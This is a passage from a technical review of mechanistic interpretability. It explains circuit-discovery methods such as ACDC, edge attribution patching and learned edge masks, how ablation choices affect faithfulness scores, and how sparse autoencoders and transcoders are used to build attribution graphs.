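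The evidence is strongest for the name movers. Path patching showed that they directly raise the logit difference, and on average they gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. Wang and colleagues also tested whether these heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name, applied the head's output-value matrix and then the unembedding matrix, and checked which tokens ranked highest. The original name ranked in the top five over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

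The rule "drop the name that appears twice" could mean "ignore the word John" or "ignore the name at that earlier position". The S-inhibition heads send both signals, but position matters more. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in S-inhibition outputs from other prompts. Outputs from a prompt with random names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Outputs from a prompt in which the first mentions of Mary and John were swapped lowered it to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit.

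The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating Mary's name should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a similar sentence about John, the error rate was 0.4%. But they noted that the S-inhibition heads then also attended to the second "Mary", which their account didn't cover.

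The early heads are less well understood. Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier, they raise the logit of B after the next A. In IOI they supply a position instead, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. Lacking time, they also skipped some checks on the weights of the induction and duplicate token heads. With all other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

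### Pruning edges one at a time

Finding this circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated the removal of unnecessary parts with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery):

1. Start with every edge in the model, at the component nearest the output.
2. Take one edge into that component and replace what it carries with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further the predictions have moved from those of the full model, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
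4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, discard the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Test the component's other edges, then move back to the components that still feed the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next number should be above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand.

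The circuit ACDC finds depends on several settings. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, and in one experiment the order in which ACDC tested the edges changed the result. With logit difference as the metric, ACDC never recovered the negative name movers in IOI, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very low thresholds. The choice of ablation made a large difference on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but it found their exact circuits when it replaced activations with zeros.

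### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, developed it from an earlier method by Neel Nanda. Take an edge from part u to part v. Let z be the output of u on the original prompt, z′ its output on the corrupted prompt, and L the metric. Then

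$$\text{change in } L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

where ∇ᵥL is the gradient, which gives the rate at which L changes as the input to v changes. The formula multiplies the size of the swap by the slope of the metric. One forward pass on each prompt supplies the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every edge. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest scores. They usually ignore the sign, since otherwise they would throw away parts like the negative name movers.

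The formula assumes that the slope stays the same from z to z′, which is often false. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates only weakly matched the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27). EAP still recovered more of the hand-found circuit than ACDC did on two out of three tasks. They suggested using EAP first to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

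EAP misses an edge's effect entirely if the metric's slope with respect to that edge is zero at the original prompt. Suppose an edge carries the value 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric rises one-for-one with this value until the value reaches 1, then stays flat. Patching the edge would lower the metric by 1, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero because the metric is flat at 3. If the metric is the KL divergence from the original output, every edge gets a score of zero, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed.

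Hanna and colleagues fixed this with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the prompts in different proportions and computes the gradient for each blend:

$$\text{score} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\big(\text{blend } k\big)$$

In the example, suppose five blends give the edge the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the lowest value and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated change is −0.6. This is still well short of the true value of −1, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant. More blends would bring the estimate closer.

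The difference was clear when Hanna and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement, where the model must follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which EAP-IG scored highly. On IOI, however, when either method used the logit difference, its circuits recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on exact activation patching quickly passed 80%.

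### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG all judge edges one by one, although the effect of removing an edge can depend on which others are present. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead adjust all the edges together. They give the edge from part j to part i a mask value between 0 and 1, which mixes its original activation y with its corrupted activation ỹ:

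$$\text{input to } i = \sum_j \big( m_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - m_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big)$$

The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to keep the predictions close to the full model's and push as many masks as possible towards zero. At the end, Bhaskar and colleagues round each mask to 0 or 1, and the edges whose mask is 1 form the circuit.

On IOI prompts built from 30 templates, this produced circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than equally faithful circuits from the next-best method. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the circuits on prompts they had not used to find them, whereas earlier studies had often used the same prompts for both. They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B on logic puzzles and kept about 0.04% of its edges. That still left roughly 1,500 edges, far more than Wang and colleagues had to interpret for IOI, and the method doesn't show what any of them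 do.

The methods differ enormously in cost. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counted the forward passes that ACDC needed for ten behaviours in GPT-2 small, which gives the range in this table:

| Method | Passes needed for one set of prompts in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Exact activation patching of every edge | About 32,500 forward |
| ACDC | 3,401 to 19,940 forward |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG with five blends | 5 forward and 5 backward, plus the runs that supply the activations |
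| Learned edge masks | 2 forward and 1 backward for every training step |

Learned masks also need more memory, because the model has to keep the outputs of all earlier parts separate instead of adding them into one residual stream.

### Comparing the methods

Researchers had tested these methods on different tasks with different metrics. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare them on the same terms, with four tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to the whole model, and measured how far each circuit's logit difference was from the model's. One of their two scores averages this gap over all sizes, so 0 is best. The table shows some of the results, including some for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions:

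| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Whole components, with integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

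EAP-IG did best on average, but four methods are almost tied on IOI in GPT-2 small, so the field's favourite test case is no longer useful for comparing good methods. The science questions are harder for all the methods. Circuits made of whole components do badly throughout, partly because including a component adds all its outgoing edges to the circuit's size. Mean ablation also does worse than ablation with corrupted prompts, but the comparison favours corrupted prompts because Mueller and colleagues used them to score every circuit.

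Averaging also gives small circuits little influence on the score, because each size counts in proportion to the range of edges it covers. A method whose circuits were useless up to 1% of the edges and perfect from 2% upwards would lose less than 0.02. Yet circuits with around 1% of the edges are the ones people might manage to interpret.

The poor result for exact patching on Qwen is surprising, because EAP is only an approximation of it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow. They also noted that measuring each edge's effect correctly may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once. Exact patching also did poorly on a model they had trained to solve IOI with a known circuit. They scored each method on how well it ranked the true edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is expected from guessing. A variant of EAP-IG that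 blends activations instead of embeddings scored 0.81, while exact patching scored 0.28.

The baselines did not include ACDC or Bhaskar's method, though the learned masks in the table come from a related technique. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* turned the benchmark into an open competition, and its leaderboard was still accepting new methods in November 2025.

### Training an agent to search

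All these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. Khadka instead used reinforcement learning to train a single policy, a small network that chooses which edges to cut, on variants of three tasks: IOI, comparing years and completing Python documentation. At each step the policy takes as input the remaining edges and how well the current circuit matches the model. It can remove up to 30 edges, remove all the edges out of one component, or stop. Training rewards it for making the circuit smaller and penalises it heavily if the match falls below a target.

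Khadka then applied the policy to seven new behaviours, such as completing acronyms and matching verbs to subjects. Without further training, it found circuits that mostly reproduced the model's predictions, and brief extra training improved them. But ACDC usually found much smaller circuits. For IOI, ACDC's circuit had 211 edges and the policy's had 1,123, although the policy's matched the model more closely (0.96 against 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match).

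The policy didn't save computation overall either. Each search took about 2,500 forward passes, fewer than ACDC, but training took about 600,000, and extra training for each new behaviour took another 40,000. Khadka acknowledges this and claims only that circuit discovery is a skill a network can learn and reuse.

The policy also cannot search the whole model, only the 3,000 candidate edges that EAP-IG selects first. Khadka had to exclude the task of continuing repeated sequences because a good circuit for it would have required about 16,000 candidates. Within the 3,000, the policy corrected some of EAP-IG's mistakes. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would have been left out of a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score alone, and removing them made the match worse for nine out of ten behaviours. Khadka also reports that the circuits contain most of the heads that earlier researchers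 had identified. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP blocks, and a circuit with hundreds of edges could easily include most of them.

Language models that act as researchers may have already read about the circuits they are tested on. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit and cites head numbers from published work. GPT-5 gets the broad outline right, but it credits the research to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering the logit of "John", when they redirect the name movers' attention. An agent that names the right heads for IOI may therefore be recalling the paper, so only an unpublished circuit can test whether it can find one.

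## Measuring how well a circuit reproduces the model

A search method returns a list of heads or edges, and researchers then check whether those parts are enough to produce the behaviour. They can't run the parts in isolation, because each one needs inputs from the rest of the model. So they ablate everything else and compute a faithfulness score.

### Raw and normalised scores

Let b be the model's average logit difference over a set of prompts, and m the average after ablating everything outside the circuit. The raw score is

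$$\frac{m}{b}$$

Wang and colleagues used this formula to get 87% for IOI.

The raw score assumes that a circuit that explains nothing would get zero, which is often wrong. Suppose the metric is accuracy at choosing among three sports. Guessing is right a third of the time, so if the full model is always right, a circuit that does no better than guessing has a raw score of 33%. The normalised score corrects for this by measuring from a baseline b′, which is the result after ablating the entire model:

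$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

An empty circuit now scores 0 and the full model scores 1. Hanna and colleagues take the baseline from the model's run on the corrupted prompts, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gets it by replacing every node with its mean.

In this invented example, the model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the circuit has 3.1:

| Baseline | Calculation | Score |
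|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 3.1 / 3.5 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 / 3.0 | 87% |
| −1.0 | 4.1 / 4.5 | 91% |

The circuit falls short of the model by 0.4 in every row, but the formulas divide this shortfall by different amounts. The example holds the circuit's output fixed for illustration, but in a real experiment, an ablation that changed the baseline would usually change the circuit's output too. The baseline matters more for a poor circuit. If the circuit's logit difference were 1.0, the three scores would be 29%, 17% and 44%.

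The baseline is often negative when the corrupted prompt has the opposite answer. In Hanna's subject-verb task, "The key on the cabinet" makes "is" more likely than "are". If the original and corrupted prompts produce equally strong preferences for opposite verbs, a circuit with no preference gets a normalised score of 50%.

Researchers also have to choose how to average over prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that averaging the percentages gives the IOI circuit a substantially higher score.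 A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. Even without these outliers, the circuit's match varied widely between prompts, so the 87% partly reflects errors in opposite directions that cancel out.

### Six choices in an ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

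One choice is the size of the parts that make up the circuit. Keeping a whole attention head keeps everything the head does, whether or not it helps with the task. Keeping only some neurons or learned features is a stricter test, so a score of 90% is harder to reach with a circuit made of neurons than with one made of heads.

Researchers also choose between ablating nodes and ablating edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in terms of specific connections but tested it by ablating nodes. This left all the connections among the 26 heads intact, including any that their account didn't use, so the test could show whether the heads were sufficient but not whether the described connections were.

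The replacement value determines what information the ablation removes. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything, including information that is the same on every prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and noted that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the model may rely on a head's usual output as a constant. They instead replaced each head's output with its mean over three-name corrupted prompts with the same template. This mean keeps the information that a name comes next, but not which name. A mean over IOI prompts would also have kept the information that a name repeats, because every IOI prompt repeats one.

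Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests whether the circuit can predict that a name comes next and also choose which name, while Wang's mean ablation tests only the choice of name. The task also depends on the prompts used to compute the mean, since a mean over ordinary web text would also remove the information that a name comes next.

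Resample ablation replaces an activation with one the model produced on a different prompt, so it can push the model towards that prompt's answer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that activation patching made good scores much easier to get but gave unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation gave more complete ones. The paper also cites objections to mean ablation, including that it can put the model into states it never normally enters and remove variation the model needs.

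Token positions matter in testing a circuit if the circuit's description includes them. According to the IOI account, the name mover heads act at the final "to". A test that keeps these heads active at every position can show whether the heads are enough, but not whether their effect comes from that position.

The last two choices are the direction of the change and the set of parts to change. Researchers can start from the original prompt and destroy information, or start from the corrupted prompt and restore it. They can do either to the circuit or to its complement, meaning everything else in the model. If the circuit is right, these should be the results:

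| Starting prompt | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ablate the complement | The model still does the task |
| Original | Ablate the circuit | The model fails |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit's original activations | The model does the task again |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement's original activations | The model still fails |

Ablating the complement and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is enough, but restoring is more lenient because the restored activations can affect the output through any connection, including those outside the circuit. Ablating and restoring can also give different results when testing a single part. If the model needs correct information from two heads at once, ablating either head breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it.

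### Three published circuits, scored again

Miller and colleagues varied these choices on three published circuits. For IOI, the closest test of Wang's claim is to ablate edges and keep the token positions Wang specified. This gave scores well over 100%, typically close to 150%, compared with the published 87%. A score of 150% means the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, so it fails to reproduce the model.

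Replacing means with activations from single three-name prompts lowered the IOI score, as did ignoring token positions. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero. The circuit scored higher when the correct name came second in the sentence rather than first, and when more prompts went into each mean. Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template.

The second circuit completes Python documentation in a four-layer transformer with no MLP blocks. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who found it in 2023, reported that it chose the right argument name on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the whole model. They had ablated nodes by replacing their activations with ones from other prompts. Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, and the circuit scored much higher when they used mean activations than when they used activations from other prompts. They judged that the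 first test would have given Heimersheim and Janiak more confidence in their circuit and the second less. The score fell sharply when the test kept edges only at the token positions the circuit specifies, although the same change had raised the IOI score. The circuit's edges therefore seem to matter at positions that its description leaves out.

The third circuit, in the model Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With resample ablation, its accuracy was 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they supplied a specific wrong answer. Mean ablation of the entire model gave roughly 33%. The 0% doesn't refute the original claim, because the circuit was proposed as the place where the model recalls the fact, not as a full list of the parts involved. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed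 performance with either kind of replacement.

The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with one of the tiny compiled transformers on which ACDC had done poorly with corrupted prompts. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x", which requires knowing the position. One edge carries only this position information, which is the same on every prompt. The circuit needs the edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. Conmy and colleagues had searched with resample ablation but checked the results against the circuit that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both steps, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

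### Fitting the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to find a replacement value that does as little unintended damage as possible. An ablation deletes information, which is the effect researchers want to measure, but it can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, if a head passes on "Mary", replacing its output with one from a prompt about Anna removes "Mary" but also adds "Anna".

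Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that best preserves the model's predictions across the task:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x \text{ with the component set to } a),\ M(x)\big)$$

where L is a measure of the difference between two predictions. Researchers usually start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. Li and Janson proved that no other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. Suppose a component has three possible replacement values, which cause losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Picking one at random gives an average loss of 0.5, while always using the best gives 0.2. An average can never be lower than its lowest term.

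On IOI, for the median head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling from random IOI prompts. The optimal constant carries no more information about the input than these replacements do, so Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. They also searched for the best circuits with 1,000 edges. With optimal ablation, the circuits' predictions differed from the model's by 62% less than with mean ablation, 88% less than with random resampling and 32% less than with matched corrupted prompts, which cause less spoofing because they share most of their words with the original.

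Li and Janson also compared circuits found by hand with circuits found by search. Under the older ablations, searches found circuits with fewer edges and 84% to 85% less error than Wang's IOI circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as Wang's had only 29% less error. Li and Janson argue that this favours optimal ablation, because people used a detailed understanding of the model to choose circuits by hand. But this argument holds only if those people found the right parts, and a faithfulness score is meant to test whether they did.

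Optimal ablation is also the most lenient test by design, since its score shows how well the circuit can do when everything outside it is held at the most favourable constants. These constants can't indicate which name is correct on a particular prompt, but they can supply anything that all the correct answers have in common. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) fitted constants for existing circuits and found that some circuits for the documentation task agreed with the model more often, but large gaps remained for IOI.

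The constants take extra work to fit because the best value for one component depends on which others are ablated. ACDC would need a new set for every circuit it tests. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by fitting each component's constant separately before the search begins. This takes less compute, but the constants may not be the best ones for the final circuit.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

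During an ablation, the parts inside a circuit still compute, but from altered inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* and ask whether it can make the worse of two circuits score higher.

Each circuit received two scores. Faithfulness, F, was the negative KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the intact model's on 100 prompts, so higher is better. Behaviour, Q, was how often the circuit's top answer matched the intact model's on 100 other prompts or, for year comparisons, how often the circuit gave a valid later year. F used zero, mean or resample ablation, while Q always used resample ablation, with activations from three other prompts in turn. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher F. Both circuits in a pair had the same size, so neither could score higher by keeping more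 of the model.

Geng and colleagues first compared circuits without a search method. They took published circuits for four tasks (IOI, year comparison, Python documentation and acronyms) and replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components with others. Scores from resample ablation misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits, depending on the task. For year comparison, switching to zero ablation raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%. Random guessing would misrank about half the pairs, so the zero-ablation score was useless as a guide to Q. In the misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit's Q was 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

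But zero ablation wasn't always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions of it, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs, while zero ablation misranked only 3.9%.

They then ran four search methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits each method returned. The table gives the percentage of circuit pairs that were misranked across the four tasks. The figure in brackets is the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair.

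| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Learned edge masks | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Changing the metric didn't help much. With resample ablation, the rate across all four methods was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference. Better search can't fix this, because the search has already found the better circuit but the other one gets a better score.

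To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits, half of them from small models with known circuits. The circuits in each pair differed in Q by at least half a percentage point, and the one with the lower Q had the higher F on both sets of prompts. The researchers then restored some of the ablated connections to the values they had when the intact model ran on the same prompt. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that gave the circuit with the higher Q the higher F, and the same restoration worked on new prompts.

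This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to misranking, but the 96% needs careful interpretation because Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 restorations per pair and counted the case as a success if any of them worked. The largest restorations brought back 80% of the groups of ablated connections, which undoes most of the ablation. The smallest restorations are more informative. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically the connections into a single component.

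### What the misranking rates show

Geng and colleagues call the circuit with the higher Q the better one, but they measure Q under resample ablation. When F uses zeros and Q uses activations from other prompts, a disagreement between them shows that the two ablations rank circuits differently, but not that zero ablation ranks them wrongly. If Q had used zeros, resample ablation might have looked like the unreliable method. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% is therefore strong evidence that the choice of ablation matters, but it can't show which circuit is closer to the mechanism in the intact model.

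This objection applies less to the rates of 13.2% to 24.4%, because both F and Q used resample ablation. But some of these disagreements are probably harmless, since a tiny change in probabilities can change the top answer. The rates also miss larger changes that leave the top answer the same. The average losses are only one or two percentage points, so a different set of test prompts could reverse some of the rankings.

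Some results support using Q. The known circuits in ten small models scored between 97.3% and 100%, and the published IOI circuit scored 99%. Q also generally fell as Geng and colleagues replaced more of a reference circuit. But the published circuit for Python documentation scored only 34%, and three of the four search methods found circuits of the same size that scored higher on average. Either that circuit is poor or its score is too low, and Q alone can't show which. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers under resample ablation without recovering the model's mechanism.

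Other behavioural tests would have the same problem as Q. Any test that runs a circuit inside the model has to replace the missing inputs with something, and the result depends partly on the replacement.

### What to report with a score

Readers can interpret a faithfulness score only if they know which experiment produced it. They need to know the metric, the formula, the value of any baseline, and the order of averaging and dividing, as well as the six choices that Miller and colleagues list, including which prompts supplied the replacement values and how many there were. Miller and colleagues think two of these choices have a right answer: a circuit described by edges needs an edge test, and a circuit described by token positions needs a test at those positions. The other choices depend on which behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain, so readers need to know that too.

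Researchers should report the circuit's size and the spread of scores across prompts along with the average score, and say whether they scored the circuit on the same prompts they used to find it. Repeating an experiment with a second ablation method shows whether the conclusion depends on the first. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for instance, runs its main experiments with zero ablation and then repeats them with mean ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also compares each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, which shows what scores circuits of that size get by chance.

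Wang's 87% means roughly that 26 heads at specified token positions preserve 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference between two names when each remaining head output is replaced with its mean over about seven three-name prompts from the same template. The MLP blocks are left intact, and no baseline is subtracted.

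## Explaining large models through learned features

The IOI circuit is made of attention heads, but a single head, like a polysemantic neuron, may do many unrelated things on different texts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built circuits out of features in *Circuit Tracing*. Under superposition, features don't match single neurons, so researchers train a second network to find them.

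### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one token after layer 12, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the standard form:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

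The encoder computes f, which has one entry per feature and is much longer than x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets its strength. Training also holds the columns of W_dec at a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

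This loss does not depend on what a feature means, so researchers label features afterwards by looking at the texts on which each is most active and the tokens it promotes. The loss also does not depend on what later layers do with a direction, so a feature can improve the reconstruction even if the model does not use it.

The penalty also distorts the activations. Suppose x lies 2 units along one feature's direction, and let f be that feature's activation. The loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the activation is 1.8 instead of 2. This is called shrinkage. TopK autoencoders avoid it by keeping only the k largest activations and dropping the penalty. JumpReLU autoencoders set every activation below a learned threshold to zero, leave the others unchanged, and penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations.

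Another problem is feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. There is also feature splitting, where a larger autoencoder divides one feature into several narrower ones. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random seed, often fewer than half of the features reappear.

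### Circuits with error terms

An autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly, so x = x̂ + ε, where x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction and ε is the error. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) included this error in their circuits as a separate node. They applied autoencoders to the outputs of attention and MLP blocks and to the residual stream. They then used gradients, much as EAP and EAP-IG do, to estimate how much each feature and error term affected the model's output.

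On subject-verb agreement, circuits needed far fewer features than neurons to reach a given faithfulness score. But removing the residual stream's error terms badly damaged performance and limited how faithful even a large circuit could become, while removing those of the attention and MLP blocks did less harm. Part of the behaviour therefore depended on nodes that nobody could interpret.

### Dark matter

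The error terms would be less worrying if they were random noise, or if they contained only rare features that a larger autoencoder would learn. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether the errors have structure. Using about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error ε and checked it on held-out activations.

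The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the autoencoder. A similar regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the size of the errors. Larger autoencoders tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

If an autoencoder has no feature for a particular direction, its error is the part of the input x along that direction, which a linear map can compute exactly. Engels and colleagues infer that autoencoders are mostly failing to learn some large linear subspaces. Errors that depend on which combination of features is active would be harder to predict with a linear map.

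In the middle layers, at a fixed number of active features, wider autoencoders had less linearly predictable error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. If that trend continues, making autoencoders wider will never remove the nonlinear error. A further experiment supports the distinction between the two kinds of error. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each kind separately, the one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its data less well and learned less interpretable features.

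The nonlinear part of the error still affects the model's predictions, since each part raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size. A better search for which features should be active barely reduced the nonlinear error, but using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier layers reduced it more. This suggests that the nonlinear error has structure, though much of it may not consist of features that an ordinary autoencoder could learn.

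### Transcoders

Autoencoders are awkward for tracing circuits because they describe activations, not the computation that produces them. Researchers can place one autoencoder before an MLP block and another after it to see which features go in and which come out, but the computation in between still passes through the block's polysemantic neurons.

A transcoder replaces the block. It takes the MLP's input x and learns to reproduce the MLP's output y through a sparse layer of features:

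$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The loss is the same as for the autoencoder, except that the error is now ‖y − ŷ‖². Each transcoder feature is a linear function of the input before its threshold is applied, so researchers can split its activation exactly into contributions from earlier features.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With xˡ for the residual stream at layer l, its features and reconstructed outputs are

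$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{l}\,x^{l}), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{dec}^{k \to l}\,a^{k}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{l}\|\,a_i^{l}\big)$$

where ‖W_dec,i‖ is the combined length of all of feature i's output directions and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty grows little once a feature is strongly active.

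Cross-layer transcoders shorten circuits. Many models amplify the same information over several layers, and separate transcoders need a new feature for it at each layer. For an analogy that ends in "Copenhagen", separate transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in layer 1. But Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other along the longer path. If the original model does this too, the shorter circuit leaves out part of the mechanism.

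### Building an attribution graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

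The researchers first built a replacement model, in which the transcoder's output replaces the output of every MLP block. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active at an average token.

The replacement's errors compound from layer to layer, so for each prompt the researchers add an error node at every layer and token position. Each node contains the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns and the layer normalisation scale factors at the values they had when the original model ran on the prompt. The result, called the local replacement model, matches every activation and logit of the original exactly. The error nodes guarantee this match however poor the transcoder is, so it is not evidence for the explanation.

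With attention and normalisation frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{l} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\,l}\big)^{\top} J_{l \to t}\; W_{enc,t}$$

Here a_s is the source's activation, W_dec,s is its output direction at layer l, and W_enc,t is the direction the target responds to. J describes how a signal travels from the source to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, without passing through another MLP block. The sum runs over layers l, from the source's layer to the one before the target's.

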